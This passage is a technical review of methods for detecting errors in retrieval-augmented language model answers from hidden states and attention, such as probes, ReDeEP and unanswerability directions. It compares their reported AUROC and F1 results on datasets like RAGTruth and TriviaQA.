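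Removal scores were poor at identifying claims the model made from memory, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. Abbas and colleagues explain that removing a passage weakens the support for every possible answer, while changing the value forces the model to choose between two answers. But they changed the value in every passage, so their test only distinguishes memory from the documents as a group. To find out which document a model used, researchers would have to change one document at a time.

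These tests need a finished answer and at least one more run of the model, so they cannot give an early warning. But their results can label which document the model used, and they could help build an early warning if a probe learned to predict that document instead of the gold document's position.

### Weak early recall in multi-step questions

A model can also have every fact it needs and fail to combine them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studied this with closed-book questions that take two to four steps. For example, to name the capital of the country where whoever wrote *Hamlet* was born, a model needs to identify Shakespeare, then England, then London. Among the questions for which Llama-3-8B answered every step correctly when asked separately, it got 1,294 wrong and 1,214 right.

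The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to see when each name becomes readable. The method takes a hidden state from the question and inserts it into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. The text the model writes for the placeholder shows what the hidden state contains.

The final answer (London) often became readable in earlier layers than the first intermediate name (Shakespeare), the opposite of what would be expected if the model worked through the steps in order. This happened in 37% of two-step questions and 70% of four-step ones, counting only correctly answered questions where both names were readable. At the last token of four-step questions, the answer first became readable around layer 4 of 32 on average.

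When the model failed a question, the names from later steps were readable less often in these early layers, especially at the last token. This is one of the few signs of error in the first third of a model. In deeper layers, the correct answer often did not become more prominent than the intermediate names.

However, the early signal may not matter much in Llama-3. When Liu and colleagues disrupted early activations at the last tokens, the probability of the correct answer fell much less than when they disrupted the tokens of the question's subject. In the older GPT-J-6B, the last tokens had the stronger effect. Patchscopes is also unreliable in early layers, where it can randomly produce common names, such as those of countries, although the reversed order remained after the researchers filtered out doubtful outputs.

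The difference is an average over groups of questions, as in Lu and colleagues' result, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether it could detect individual errors. The difference may also not appear when the model is given retrieved documents, because it can copy the intermediate names from the text instead of recalling them.

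## How relevant, distracting and random documents change hidden states

Lu and colleagues put a gold document in every prompt, so their probes only had to identify it. A real search may return only documents that resemble the question but don't answer it, and a useful error detector would have to distinguish these from documents that do. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation), Yeh and Li (2026) compared how different kinds of documents change a model's hidden states from layer to layer.

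### Documents and questions

The study tested three models, Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, on 200 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA (quiz questions), PopQA (questions about mostly obscure people and things) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several unstated steps). For each question, it retrieved 20 chunks of 256 words from a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens.

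GPT-5 was then given the correct answer and labelled each chunk as relevant or distracting. A relevant document contains the answer or part of the evidence for it, while a distracting one only resembles the question. For random documents, Yeh and Li used chunks that the search had returned for a different question. They checked 50 labels by hand, agreed with every "relevant" label, and found that fewer than 5% of the distracting documents gave indirect hints.

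One question is who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. The relevant document names Jimi Hendrix. The distracting document, apparently from a podcast page, mentions Monterey Pop, 1967 and "burn it up", but not Hendrix. The random document is a list of film trivia.

A question counts as easy for a model if the model answers it correctly without documents, and as hard otherwise. For Gemma, 150 of the 200 TriviaQA questions were easy, compared with 66 of the 200 PopQA questions.

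In the main experiment, each prompt contained either no document or one that was relevant, distracting or random. Yeh and Li saved the hidden state of the last prompt token after each layer and plotted these states with PCA.

### When the document types separate

At layer 12 of Llama 4's 48 layers, the hidden states for relevant, distracting and random documents overlap, but they lie far from those for prompts without a document. By layer 23, the hidden states for random documents form their own cluster. Those for relevant and distracting documents stay mixed until about layer 35 and still partly overlap at the last layer.

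The model can recognize a random document from its topic alone. The podcast page has the same topic, festival and year as the question, so the model has to work out that the page doesn't identify the guitarist. This evidence suggests that the hardest error to detect early is an answer based on a plausible but wrong passage.

It is also the error that most needs a warning. The table shows how Gemma responded on TriviaQA, in percent. The base model was trained only to continue text, while the tuned model was trained further to follow instructions.

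| Model and document | Easy: right | Easy: wrong | Easy: refused | Hard: right | Hard: wrong | Hard: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, relevant | 92.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 52.5 | 35.6 | 11.9 |
| Base, distracting | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 14.8 | 72.4 | 12.8 |
| Base, random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 65.4 | 19.0 |
| Tuned, relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
| Tuned, distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 74.2 |
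| Tuned, random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 98.1 |

The tuned model almost never gives a wrong answer when it receives a random document, because it refuses to answer. When the document is distracting, it answers wrongly 25% to 30% of the time, even on questions it could have answered from memory. For tuned Gemma, the hidden states for random documents separate first, but these documents lead to almost no wrong answers that need detecting.

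### Large shifts and refusal

Yeh and Li measured the shift as the cosine similarity between the last layer's hidden states with and without a document. Models tended to refuse when the similarity was low, meaning the shift was large. Random documents caused large shifts in the tuned Gemma model, but most of these shifts and refusals were absent in the base model. On easy questions with a random document, the base model refused 3.8% of the time and the tuned model refused 97.6% of the time.

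The size of the effect varies. When given a random document, tuned Llama 4 refused to answer easy TriviaQA questions only 58.8% of the time. Base models can also refuse fairly often, as Gemma did in 35.8% of its responses to hard questions from Natural Questions with random documents.

Yeh and Li interpret the shift as a sign that the model detects useless text. But some link between shift and refusal is unavoidable at the last layer, because that hidden state determines the first token of the response. The state must differ between a response that begins "The document does not mention" and one that begins "Jimi". The separation at layer 23 is better evidence of detection because it occurs well before the output. Whether or not the model detects useless text, a large shift mostly identifies prompts that the model will refuse to answer anyway.

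The more useful cases are those where the reader should refuse but doesn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied such cases in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), using ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two of their datasets supply passages, and the third is closed-book. At the end of the prompt, they subtracted the score of the most likely token to begin a refusal from the score of the most likely token to begin an answer. The sign of this difference matched whether the model then answered or refused in 97.6% of cases.

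On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to typically about 5% of the attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour refusal, which are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that used the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at deciding whether to answer than the model's own preference. The model therefore contains some information about which questions are unanswerable, but this information has too little effect on its output.

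### Why relevant documents barely move the final state

After layer 35 in Llama 4, the hidden states for relevant documents move towards those for prompts without a document, and by layer 46 the two groups are close. This is expected on easy questions, because the document supports the answer the model would have given anyway. The document can also make the model more confident. Among questions answered correctly both with and without the document, the answer's average log-probability was significantly higher with it in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in none of the three that used Natural Questions.

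The final state also seems to move little on hard questions, even though a relevant document changed most of the answers on TriviaQA. By definition, Gemma got none of its hard questions right without documents, yet with a relevant document 65.2% of the tuned model's responses were correct. This seems to conflict with Yeh and Li's conclusion that relevant documents often fail to influence the model when it lacks the knowledge itself. A change from one name to another may look small in the plot because the difference between answering and refusing is so much larger.

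Even with a relevant document, tuned Gemma answered wrongly in 28% to 35% of its responses to hard questions, depending on the dataset, and Llama 4 in 16% to 56%. The 56% comes from StrategyQA, where a relevant document may contain only one of several facts the model needs, so some of these errors may come from missing evidence rather than misreading.

The appendix tests the pictures with linear probes. Yeh and Li reduced the hidden states to 16 coordinates, scaled each to length 1, and measured both the probe's accuracy and the average distance of the points from its dividing boundary,

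d = (1/N) Σ |w·xᵢ + b| / ‖w‖

where w and b are the probe's weights and bias. The probe separated prompts without a document from those with a random document almost perfectly. It also separated prompts without a document from those with a relevant one very accurately, although the plots show these two groups close together. The difference was in the distance, which for Gemma on TriviaQA was 0.78 in the first comparison and 0.31 in the second.

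Distance alone is a poor measure of separability because the formula also includes points on the wrong side of the boundary. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the distance between hidden states with no document and those with a relevant one was 0.25. It was 0.26 in another comparison, where the probe was right only 60% of the time.

### One relevant document among others

Because real prompts usually contain several documents, Yeh and Li combined one relevant document with three distracting or three random ones, in shuffled order. In the plots, the final hidden states stayed close to those for the relevant document alone. They conclude that one relevant document stabilises the model and that accuracy is largely preserved.

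Adding three distracting documents lowered accuracy on hard questions in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 13.7 percentage points. On easy questions, the average loss was 5.5 points. Random documents lowered accuracy on hard questions by only 2.5 points on average, and raised it in four combinations. When the models received all 20 retrieved documents, accuracy on hard questions was on average 9 points lower than with a relevant document alone. For Llama 4 on TriviaQA, it fell from 62.8% to 43.8%. Each group has only 41 to 134 hard questions, so the individual figures are noisy, but the harm from distracting documents is consistent.

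In the set-up closest to real retrieval, distracting documents cause additional errors but hardly change the plots. The probes also often failed to distinguish a relevant document alone from one accompanied by distracting documents, with accuracy between 46% and 74% on three of the datasets. On StrategyQA, accuracy was 98% for Gemma and 93% for Llama 4, but only 51% for Qwen.

### Probes for missing evidence

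None of the appendix's comparisons is directly between relevant and distracting documents, so the finding that the two never fully separate is based on two-dimensional plots. The probes separated other groups that looked close in those plots. Yeh and Li also examined only the last prompt token, and they acknowledge that other tokens could be more informative. Even the last token contains finer detail than the plots suggest, since Lu and colleagues could read the gold document's position from it.

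*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Each MuSiQue question appeared twice, once with all its supporting paragraphs and once with one of them replaced by the most similar paragraph that lacked the needed fact, as might happen in a search step. A classifier that saw only which words the text contained scored an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance. Logistic regression on the last prompt token's hidden state scored at least 0.44 higher.

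The probes also worked on a dataset they weren't trained on. Those trained on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD, reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 on MuSiQue, and those trained on MuSiQue reached 0.77 to 0.90 on SQuAD 2.0. The probes can't have relied on a quirk of one dataset, so plausible but insufficient text does change the hidden state in a way they can detect, and the PCA plots understate this change.

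It is less clear how early the trace appears. Kamiński and colleagues used one layer per model for all their datasets, and for three of the models it was layer 29 or 31 out of at most 49. They chose these layers based on average performance, so the trace could begin in an earlier layer.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a usable signal near the middle of Llama-3-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-3-12B (48 layers). Their method has four steps:

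1. For each layer and each of the last few prompt tokens, they subtract the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. This gives a direction v.
2. They add each candidate v to the model's hidden states and measure how much more likely the model becomes to respond "unanswerable".
3. They keep the direction with the strongest effect.
4. They score a new prompt by how far its hidden state h extends along that direction, h·v/‖v‖, and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold.

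The method caught about 83% of unanswerable test questions from the dataset that supplied the direction, while a trained classifier caught about 87%. On other datasets, the method's rate fell by 7.4% on average and the classifier's by 30.2%. Adding the direction strongly enough made the models refuse in 96% of cases. This is better evidence that the models use the signal than a probe's accuracy is, though the direction may partly represent refusal itself.

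Both studies had trouble with the threshold. Lavi and colleagues found that the best threshold varied between datasets, and got better results by resetting it for each one. Kamiński and colleagues tested a probe on types of question that were not in its training data. In the two models where they examined the threshold, it flagged 94% to 99% of the maths problems but no SQuAD questions, although the probe's scores usually ranked questions within a dataset better than chance. In all four models in this test, using the probe to decide when to refuse worked better than leaving the model alone, but 5 to 9 percentage points worse than adding a one-line instruction to refuse when unsure. Anyone using such a probe on a new document collection would need labelled examples from that collection.

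### Documents that disagree

A prompt can also contain enough evidence for an answer but include documents that contradict each other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish conflicting sets of documents from consistent ones. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers for most of their six types of conflict.

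Conflicts between documents from different times, or about different things with the same name, became detectable earliest, while misinformation and faulty reasoning became detectable later. Similarly, in Yeh and Li's study, a mismatch of topic showed earlier than a missing answer. However, Yang and colleagues had added explicit dates to many documents in the first group, so the probe may have picked up the dates instead of the conflict.

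Llama often failed to resolve conflicts that the probe could detect in its hidden states. Conflicts over time were among the types the probe detected earliest, but Llama answered only 19.5% of the questions about them correctly, its lowest score on the three types with a single right answer. Its final hidden state tended to be closer to the state produced by the first document alone than to the states produced by the other documents. When the researchers shifted the hidden states towards an even balance between the documents, accuracy on these questions rose to 38.7%.

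Documents can also contradict what the model learned in training. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compared Qwen models' hidden states for statements that agreed with this knowledge and statements that conflicted with it. In all four model sizes, the difference was greatest at the deepest layer measured, although it didn't grow steadily with depth. Adding irrelevant passages that resembled the question made the two groups harder to tell apart, which is a problem for a probe applied to a whole prompt of mixed documents. The paper's system therefore splits documents into single statements and drops the least relevant ones before applying a probe.

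### Bad documents and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of distracting documents would miss many wrong answers. Suppose tuned Gemma receives a relevant document for half of its prompts and a distracting one for the other half, and responds at the rates shown above for hard TriviaQA questions. Flagging every distracting document would catch 47% of the wrong answers (25.1 of every 52.9) and miss the rest, which occur with a relevant document. Excluding refusals, the detector's AUROC for wrong answers would be 0.73.

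A detector of missing evidence would often flag correct answers from base Gemma on easy questions, where 79.5% of responses are right despite a distracting document. It would also fail to flag a prompt with one relevant and three distracting documents, because the evidence is there, even though such prompts produce more errors.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found the same gap in closed-book tests on five models. A probe on the last prompt token separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Much of this separation came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier given only the words reached 0.87. On real user questions, some with false premises, hidden-state probes reached only 0.69 to 0.73.

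Wagner then trained the probe without any wrongly answered questions, so that it could not learn to group them with the correctly answered ones. It still classified most of them as correctly answered, and separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. A different probe, trained directly on right and wrong answers, reached 0.80 to 0.88 in the three larger models. The last prompt token therefore contains information about whether the answer will be wrong, but a probe trained to recognise unanswerable questions misses much of it.

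## Whether an answer comes from the documents or from training

The retrieved documents can contain everything needed to answer a question and still have little effect on the answer, because the reader may rely on its parametric knowledge instead. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector for such cases. Like the ICR Probe, it associates attention with the prompt and the feed-forward blocks with parametric knowledge, but it scores each source separately.

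### Unfaithful answers and wrong answers

An answer is unfaithful if the supplied documents contradict it or don't support it, and wrong if it is false. If the documents don't name the actor who plays Jason and the reader model answers "Steve Burton", the answer is unfaithful but right. Li and colleagues call this a lucky guess. If a document mistakenly names Gerhardt as the actor and the reader model copies the name, the answer is faithful but wrong. Many papers call both problems hallucination, which hides the difference.

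ReDeEP and most of its competitors look for unfaithful responses, and the labels usually come from people who compare each response with its documents. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled each sentence separately, and a response counted as unfaithful if the documents contradicted or didn't mention even one of its sentences. Chen and colleagues note that such a response can still be factually correct.

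A perfect detector of unfaithful answers can therefore be mediocre at detecting wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, including 15 that the documents don't support. Of the 25 wrong answers, 10 repeat a false claim from a document and the other 15 are unsupported. The detector flags the 30 unsupported answers, half of which are right, and misses the 10 that repeat a false claim. Its AUROC for wrong answers is 0.70.

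### How ReDeEP computes its two scores

The external context score measures how closely a new token resembles the document text that an attention head is attending to. For each token the model writes, and for each head h in layer l, ReDeEP proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the tokens of the retrieved text by the attention they receive from the head and keeps the top 10%.
2. It averages the final-layer hidden states of those tokens, which gives a vector e.
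3. It computes the cosine similarity between e and the new token's own final-layer hidden state x:

E(l, h) = e·x / (|e||x|)

For example, a head might attend to 20 document tokens. The top two have final states of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so e is (0.8, 0.4). A new token at (1, 1) scores 0.95, and one at (0, 1) scores 0.45.

Both vectors come from the last layer, even when the attention head is in an early one. The score therefore can't show that an error is visible in early layers, and it can't be computed until the model has processed the token through every layer.

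The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction. ReDeEP takes the hidden state just before and just after the block and converts each into next-token probabilities, as Lu and colleagues did to see when an answer forms. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

P(l) = JSD(q(x before the block), q(x after the block))

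where q is the conversion. Suppose "Burton" and "Gerhardt" are the only possible next tokens. If the block changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.19. If it changes them only to 0.75 and 0.25, the score is 0.003.

This score reflects the size of the change, whatever caused it, so a feed-forward block could also score highly when it processes information that attention has just brought in from a document. *FACTUM* (2026) criticises ReDeEP for treating the two pathways as independent. It also objects that the external score covers the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, but Sun and colleagues' formula counts only attention to the retrieved text.

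*InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides some independent support for the division of labour. A classifier used attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and hidden states from all layers at the last prompt token to predict whether Llama-2-7B would answer correctly. The attention outputs mattered most for tasks such as reading comprehension, and the feed-forward outputs for factual recall. On SQuAD, the best version was right about 80.7% of answers, compared with 52.2% for the answer's log-probability. But the researchers fixed the threshold at 0.5, which may have put the log-probability at a disadvantage.

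### Late layers, copying heads and causal tests

Sun and colleagues compared both scores between faithful and unfaithful responses by Llama-2-7B-Chat on the training part of RAGTruth, a hand-labelled dataset that covers question answering, news summaries and turning structured data into prose. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average external score was higher for faithful responses. The parametric score was higher for unfaithful responses mainly in the later feed-forward blocks.

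The heads with the clearest differences were often copying heads, whose weights tend to pass on a token's identity unchanged. A head's tendency to copy correlated moderately with two measures of its association with unfaithful responses (0.41 and 0.46).

A low external score may mean that the head attended to the wrong text or that the model lost the information afterwards. Sun and colleagues took unfaithful responses and used GPT-4o to check whether the document passage that received the most attention was the relevant one. GPT-4o classified it as relevant in 77.5% of cases. As in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the model had often located the evidence but failed to use it.

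Two interventions tested whether these components affect the output:

- The researchers replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random noise. For comparison, they did the same to nearby heads in the same layers.
- They multiplied the output of the five feed-forward blocks most associated with unfaithful responses by ten. For comparison, they did the same to blocks in adjacent layers.

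In both tests, faithful responses became much less likely than in the comparison group, so the components clearly matter for producing faithful text. But a tenfold increase is drastic, and a drop in the probability of a faithful response doesn't show that parametric knowledge replaced the documents.

A milder intervention strengthened the copying heads and weakened the selected feed-forward blocks whenever a token's risk score was too high. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than the unmodified model's. This is better evidence that the balance between the components affects faithfulness, but it doesn't validate each score separately.

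### Combining the scores

ReDeEP adds up the parametric scores of selected feed-forward blocks, subtracts the external scores of selected copying heads, and averages over the response's tokens:

H = average over tokens of [α Σ P(l) − β Σ E(l, h)]

With one block, one head, α = 1 and β = 0.6, a token with P = 0.19 and E = 0.45 scores −0.08, and a token with P = 0.003 and E = 0.95 scores −0.57. The first token is riskier because its score is higher.

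Sun and colleagues tuned the weights and the number of heads and blocks for each model and dataset. On RAGTruth, they used 10 feed-forward blocks for Llama-2-7B, but 30 of the 32 for Llama-3-8B. The parametric part of the Llama-3 detector therefore uses almost every layer, even though the original analysis pointed to late layers.

A second version of ReDeEP uses attention to pair each chunk of the response with a chunk of the documents, then compares the two with a separate text-embedding model. Its external score therefore depends on how similar the paired chunks are, and the reader's internal activity only determines which chunks are compared.

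The table gives the AUROC for ranking unfaithful responses above faithful ones. Dolly is a set of summarisation, question-answering and information-extraction tasks with accurate documents. The first three rows are measures of output confidence, and SAPLMA is the hidden-state probe that Zhang and colleagues also used for comparison.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B, Dolly | Llama-3-8B, RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B, Dolly |
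|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (from average token log-probability) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Entropy over several samples | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Energy (from unnormalised output scores) | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ReDeEP, chunks | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The chunk version beats all three output scores in every column, and the token version does so in all but one. For Llama-2-13B, both versions reached 0.82 on RAGTruth, and the chunk version reached 0.84 on Dolly. But the paper lists identical output-confidence results for Llama-2-13B and the 7B model, almost certainly a copying error, so they can't serve as a comparison.

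Neither the external score nor the parametric score is consistently more useful. For the token version on RAGTruth, adding the parametric score to the external score raises the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 across the three models. For the chunk version on Dolly with Llama-3, adding the external score to the parametric score raises it only from 0.733 to 0.735.

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) reran ReDeEP and the output scores and found a smaller advantage for ReDeEP. On RAGTruth, ReDeEP beat entropy by at most 0.04 in four models. On HalluRAG, a question-answering dataset, entropy did better in all three models tested. In Llama-2-7B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.68 for ReDeEP.

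LUMINA argues that Sun and colleagues linked their two scores to unfaithful responses without showing that the scores measure the use of documents or parametric knowledge. LUMINA measures document use by how much the next-token probabilities change when random documents replace the retrieved ones. It measures the use of parametric knowledge by how late in the layers the final prediction forms. Both measures passed basic checks. For instance, the parametric measure was higher on average when the model had no documents, but with more than 65,000 tokens, even a small average difference would pass such a check. On HalluRAG, LUMINA's AUROC for Llama-2-7B was 0.92, only slightly above that of entropy.

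### A mixture of tasks inflates the results

RAGTruth's three tasks differ greatly in how often models are unfaithful. Llama-2-7B was unfaithful in 86% of its data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the task. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025), a rule that flagged every data-to-text response and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71 for this model, close to ReDeEP's 0.73.

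The next table shows the AUROC of ReDeEP's token version when the researchers tested each task separately.

| Model | Question answering | Summaries | Data-to-text | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

For retrieval-augmented question answering, 0.60 to 0.65 is the more relevant result. It is above chance but too low for a reliable warning.

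A plain logistic regression probe on the hidden states of layer 15 of 32 in Llama-2-7B did slightly better than ReDeEP, scoring 0.69 on question answering and 0.80 on all tasks together. Dubanowska and colleagues report the best layer, which favours the probe somewhat, but ReDeEP's settings were also tuned. The result suggests that a middle layer holds at least as much information about unfaithful responses as ReDeEP's two scores.

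Neither method worked on new data. When tuned or trained on RAGTruth, both had an AUROC of about 0.51 to 0.52 on SQuAD. For Llama-3-8B on Dolly, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings from RAGTruth. By contrast, Kamiński and colleagues' probes for missing evidence transferred well between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. This may be because missing evidence looks similar across datasets, while a response can be unfaithful in many ways.

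Longer documents also cause problems. Documents in TRIVIA+, a dataset that Chen and colleagues built, average about 9,300 characters, and some exceed 90,000. ReDeEP's F1 was 0.63 and 0.61 on RAGTruth for the two Llama-2 models, but only about 0.53 on TRIVIA+, where it couldn't process 14% to 22% of the responses because the prompts were too long. About 35% of TRIVIA+ responses are unfaithful, so flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.52.

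### Predicting right and wrong answers without documents

*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used internal activity to predict whether an answer was right, which is closer to what a user wants to know. In the first experiment, which was closed-book, six models answered questions from TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) learned to separate right answers from wrong ones.

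One classifier used the hidden state from the step that produced the first answer token, taken from the best layer for each model. Another converted every layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities and used features such as their entropy and the rank of the chosen token. For comparison, the researchers asked each model how confident it was in its answer. The table gives the TriviaQA results.

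| Model | Accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome | Accuracy, hidden state | AUROC, hidden state | AUROC, predictions from all layers | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.9% | 75.9% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.1% | 67.9% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-7B | 62.1% | 70.2% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.5% | 78.5% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
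| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 78.2% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.5% | 74.9% | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues describe the hidden-state classifier as about 75% accurate. Its average here is 74%, about 11 percentage points above the 63% average for constant guessing. The gain ranges from 5 points for Gemma to more than 21 for Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, the classifier's accuracy was between 67% and 80%, compared with 54% to 72% for constant guessing.

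The predictions from all layers usually gave a much better ranking than a single hidden state. But for Llama-3-8B, prompting the model for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.78, almost as high as the 0.79 from all its layers' predictions.

The experiments gave different results on how early the signal appears. Classifiers trained on hidden states did better on later layers, but those trained on one layer's next-token predictions did about as well on earlier layers as on later ones. When the classifier had every layer's predictions, the most important features were the last layer's entropy and cross-entropy, which both come directly from the output. In all six models, a classifier without the last layer still did better than one with only the last layer. The earlier layers therefore add information, although much of the signal is also in the output.

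ReDeEP's parametric score alone had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU. Liu and colleagues expected a high score to indicate a correct answer, since closed-book questions require parametric knowledge. ReDeEP treats a high score as a sign of possible error because it assumes the answer should come from the documents. The same score could therefore have opposite meanings depending on whether the model is given documents.

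### Correct, incorrect and irrelevant documents

In the second experiment, each TriviaQA question came with one of three documents. The correct document was the original evidence, or a summary of the evidence if the original was long. For the incorrect document, a language model had replaced every mention of the right answer with a wrong one. The irrelevant document belonged to a different question.

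The six models answered 82% to 91% of questions correctly with the correct document and 44% to 75% with no document. With the incorrect document, accuracy fell to between 30% and 41%. Many of the additional errors were probably faithful to the document, because the models repeated its incorrect content. A detector that flags only unfaithful answers would miss these errors.

Liu and colleagues then combined ReDeEP's scores as

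Ψ = external score − λ · parametric score

where λ puts the two on the same scale. They averaged the scores over all layers, which gives no indication of where the signal starts. For each question, they checked whether Ψ was higher with the correct document than with one of the others. They compared this with the log-likelihood gain. Like the score for removing a document, it is an answer's log-probability with the document minus its log-probability without it, but it uses the true answer instead of the model's own. The table shows how often each measure ranked the correct document higher.

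| Model | Ψ, correct over incorrect | Ψ, correct over irrelevant | Gain, correct over incorrect | Gain, correct over irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.5% | 86.3% | 83.9% | 76.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 70.2% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2% | 89.6% | 82.6% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.9% | 70.6% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 79.2% | 84.3% | 84.8% | 76.6% |

The log-likelihood gain can't be part of a working detector, because computing it requires the true answer. Ψ can be computed without the true answer, but the test always compared two documents for the same question, one of them known to be correct. A user with a single answer would need a threshold that works across questions, and the experiment didn't test one.

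The models stated higher confidence with the correct document than with the incorrect one for only about 20% of questions. Ties counted as failures, and the models may often have stated the same confidence for both documents, which could explain why the result is worse than guessing.

It isn't obvious why Ψ should be lower when the model follows an incorrect document. Perhaps the false answer conflicts with what the model learned in training, and this conflict changes the scores. If so, Ψ would be much less useful for questions about facts the model never learned, where users depend most on the documents.

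### Tracing an answer through its own earlier text

A response can also draw on what the model has already written. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, take this into account by building a graph of which pieces of text contributed to which:

1. For each token the model writes, a method called layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the layers and divides the token's output score among all earlier tokens.
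2. The system splits the documents and the response into fragments, such as sentences, and keeps only the words that carry meaning, including names, nouns, verbs and negations.
3. It averages the contributions over the words of a response fragment. The largest contribution from any word in an earlier fragment becomes the strength of the link between the two.
4. It keeps the strongest links. One option is to cut the list at the largest drop, so strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 would leave two links.
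5. A small language model reads each response fragment together with its linked sources and decides whether they support it. The system flags the response if too many fragments lack support.

Unsupported fragments tended to depend more on the model's earlier output and less on the documents. An early mistake could therefore affect later sentences without any new contribution from parametric knowledge, and ReDeEP's two scores don't distinguish this case. The method is slow because it calculates gradients through the model for every token, and it only works on text that the model has already written.

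On RAGTruth, its F1 was 76.6 for responses by Llama-7B and 81.8 for those by Llama-13B. The best earlier method, which uses relevance propagation without a graph, scored 73.5 and 75.9. Hu and colleagues didn't compare their method with ReDeEP. They also seem to have calculated F1 on different classes for different methods. They describe their own recall as recall on correct samples, but one competitor's recall of 89.47% for Llama-13B equals 357 of the 399 unfaithful responses, which suggests it was measured on those. If their own F1 is for faithful responses, always answering "faithful" would score about 75 for Llama-13B, only about 7 points below their method.

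### Using a small model to check a larger one

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied ReDeEP's scores to answers from a closed reader, GPT-4.1 mini. It computed the scores with Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 28 layers, as that model processed the answers. The questions were about company financial reports. The classifier started with 476 features, one external score for each of the 448 attention heads and one parametric score for each layer. It was trained on labels from other models, so its results partly measure agreement with those models.

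| Detector | F1, answers by Qwen3-0.6B | F1, answers by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the two scores | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked directly | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| RAGAS (checks each claim with GPT-4.1) | 77.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 84.4 | 76.9 |

The classifier did far better than the small model did when asked directly, and nearly as well as GPT-5 on the answers by GPT-4.1 mini. It caught 94% of the unfaithful ones, but about 37% of the answers it flagged were faithful. In Qwen, as in Llama-2, the later feed-forward blocks had higher parametric scores for unfaithful answers. However, Tan and colleagues found no link between copying heads and the external score in Qwen, so that part of Sun and colleagues' explanation may not apply to every model.

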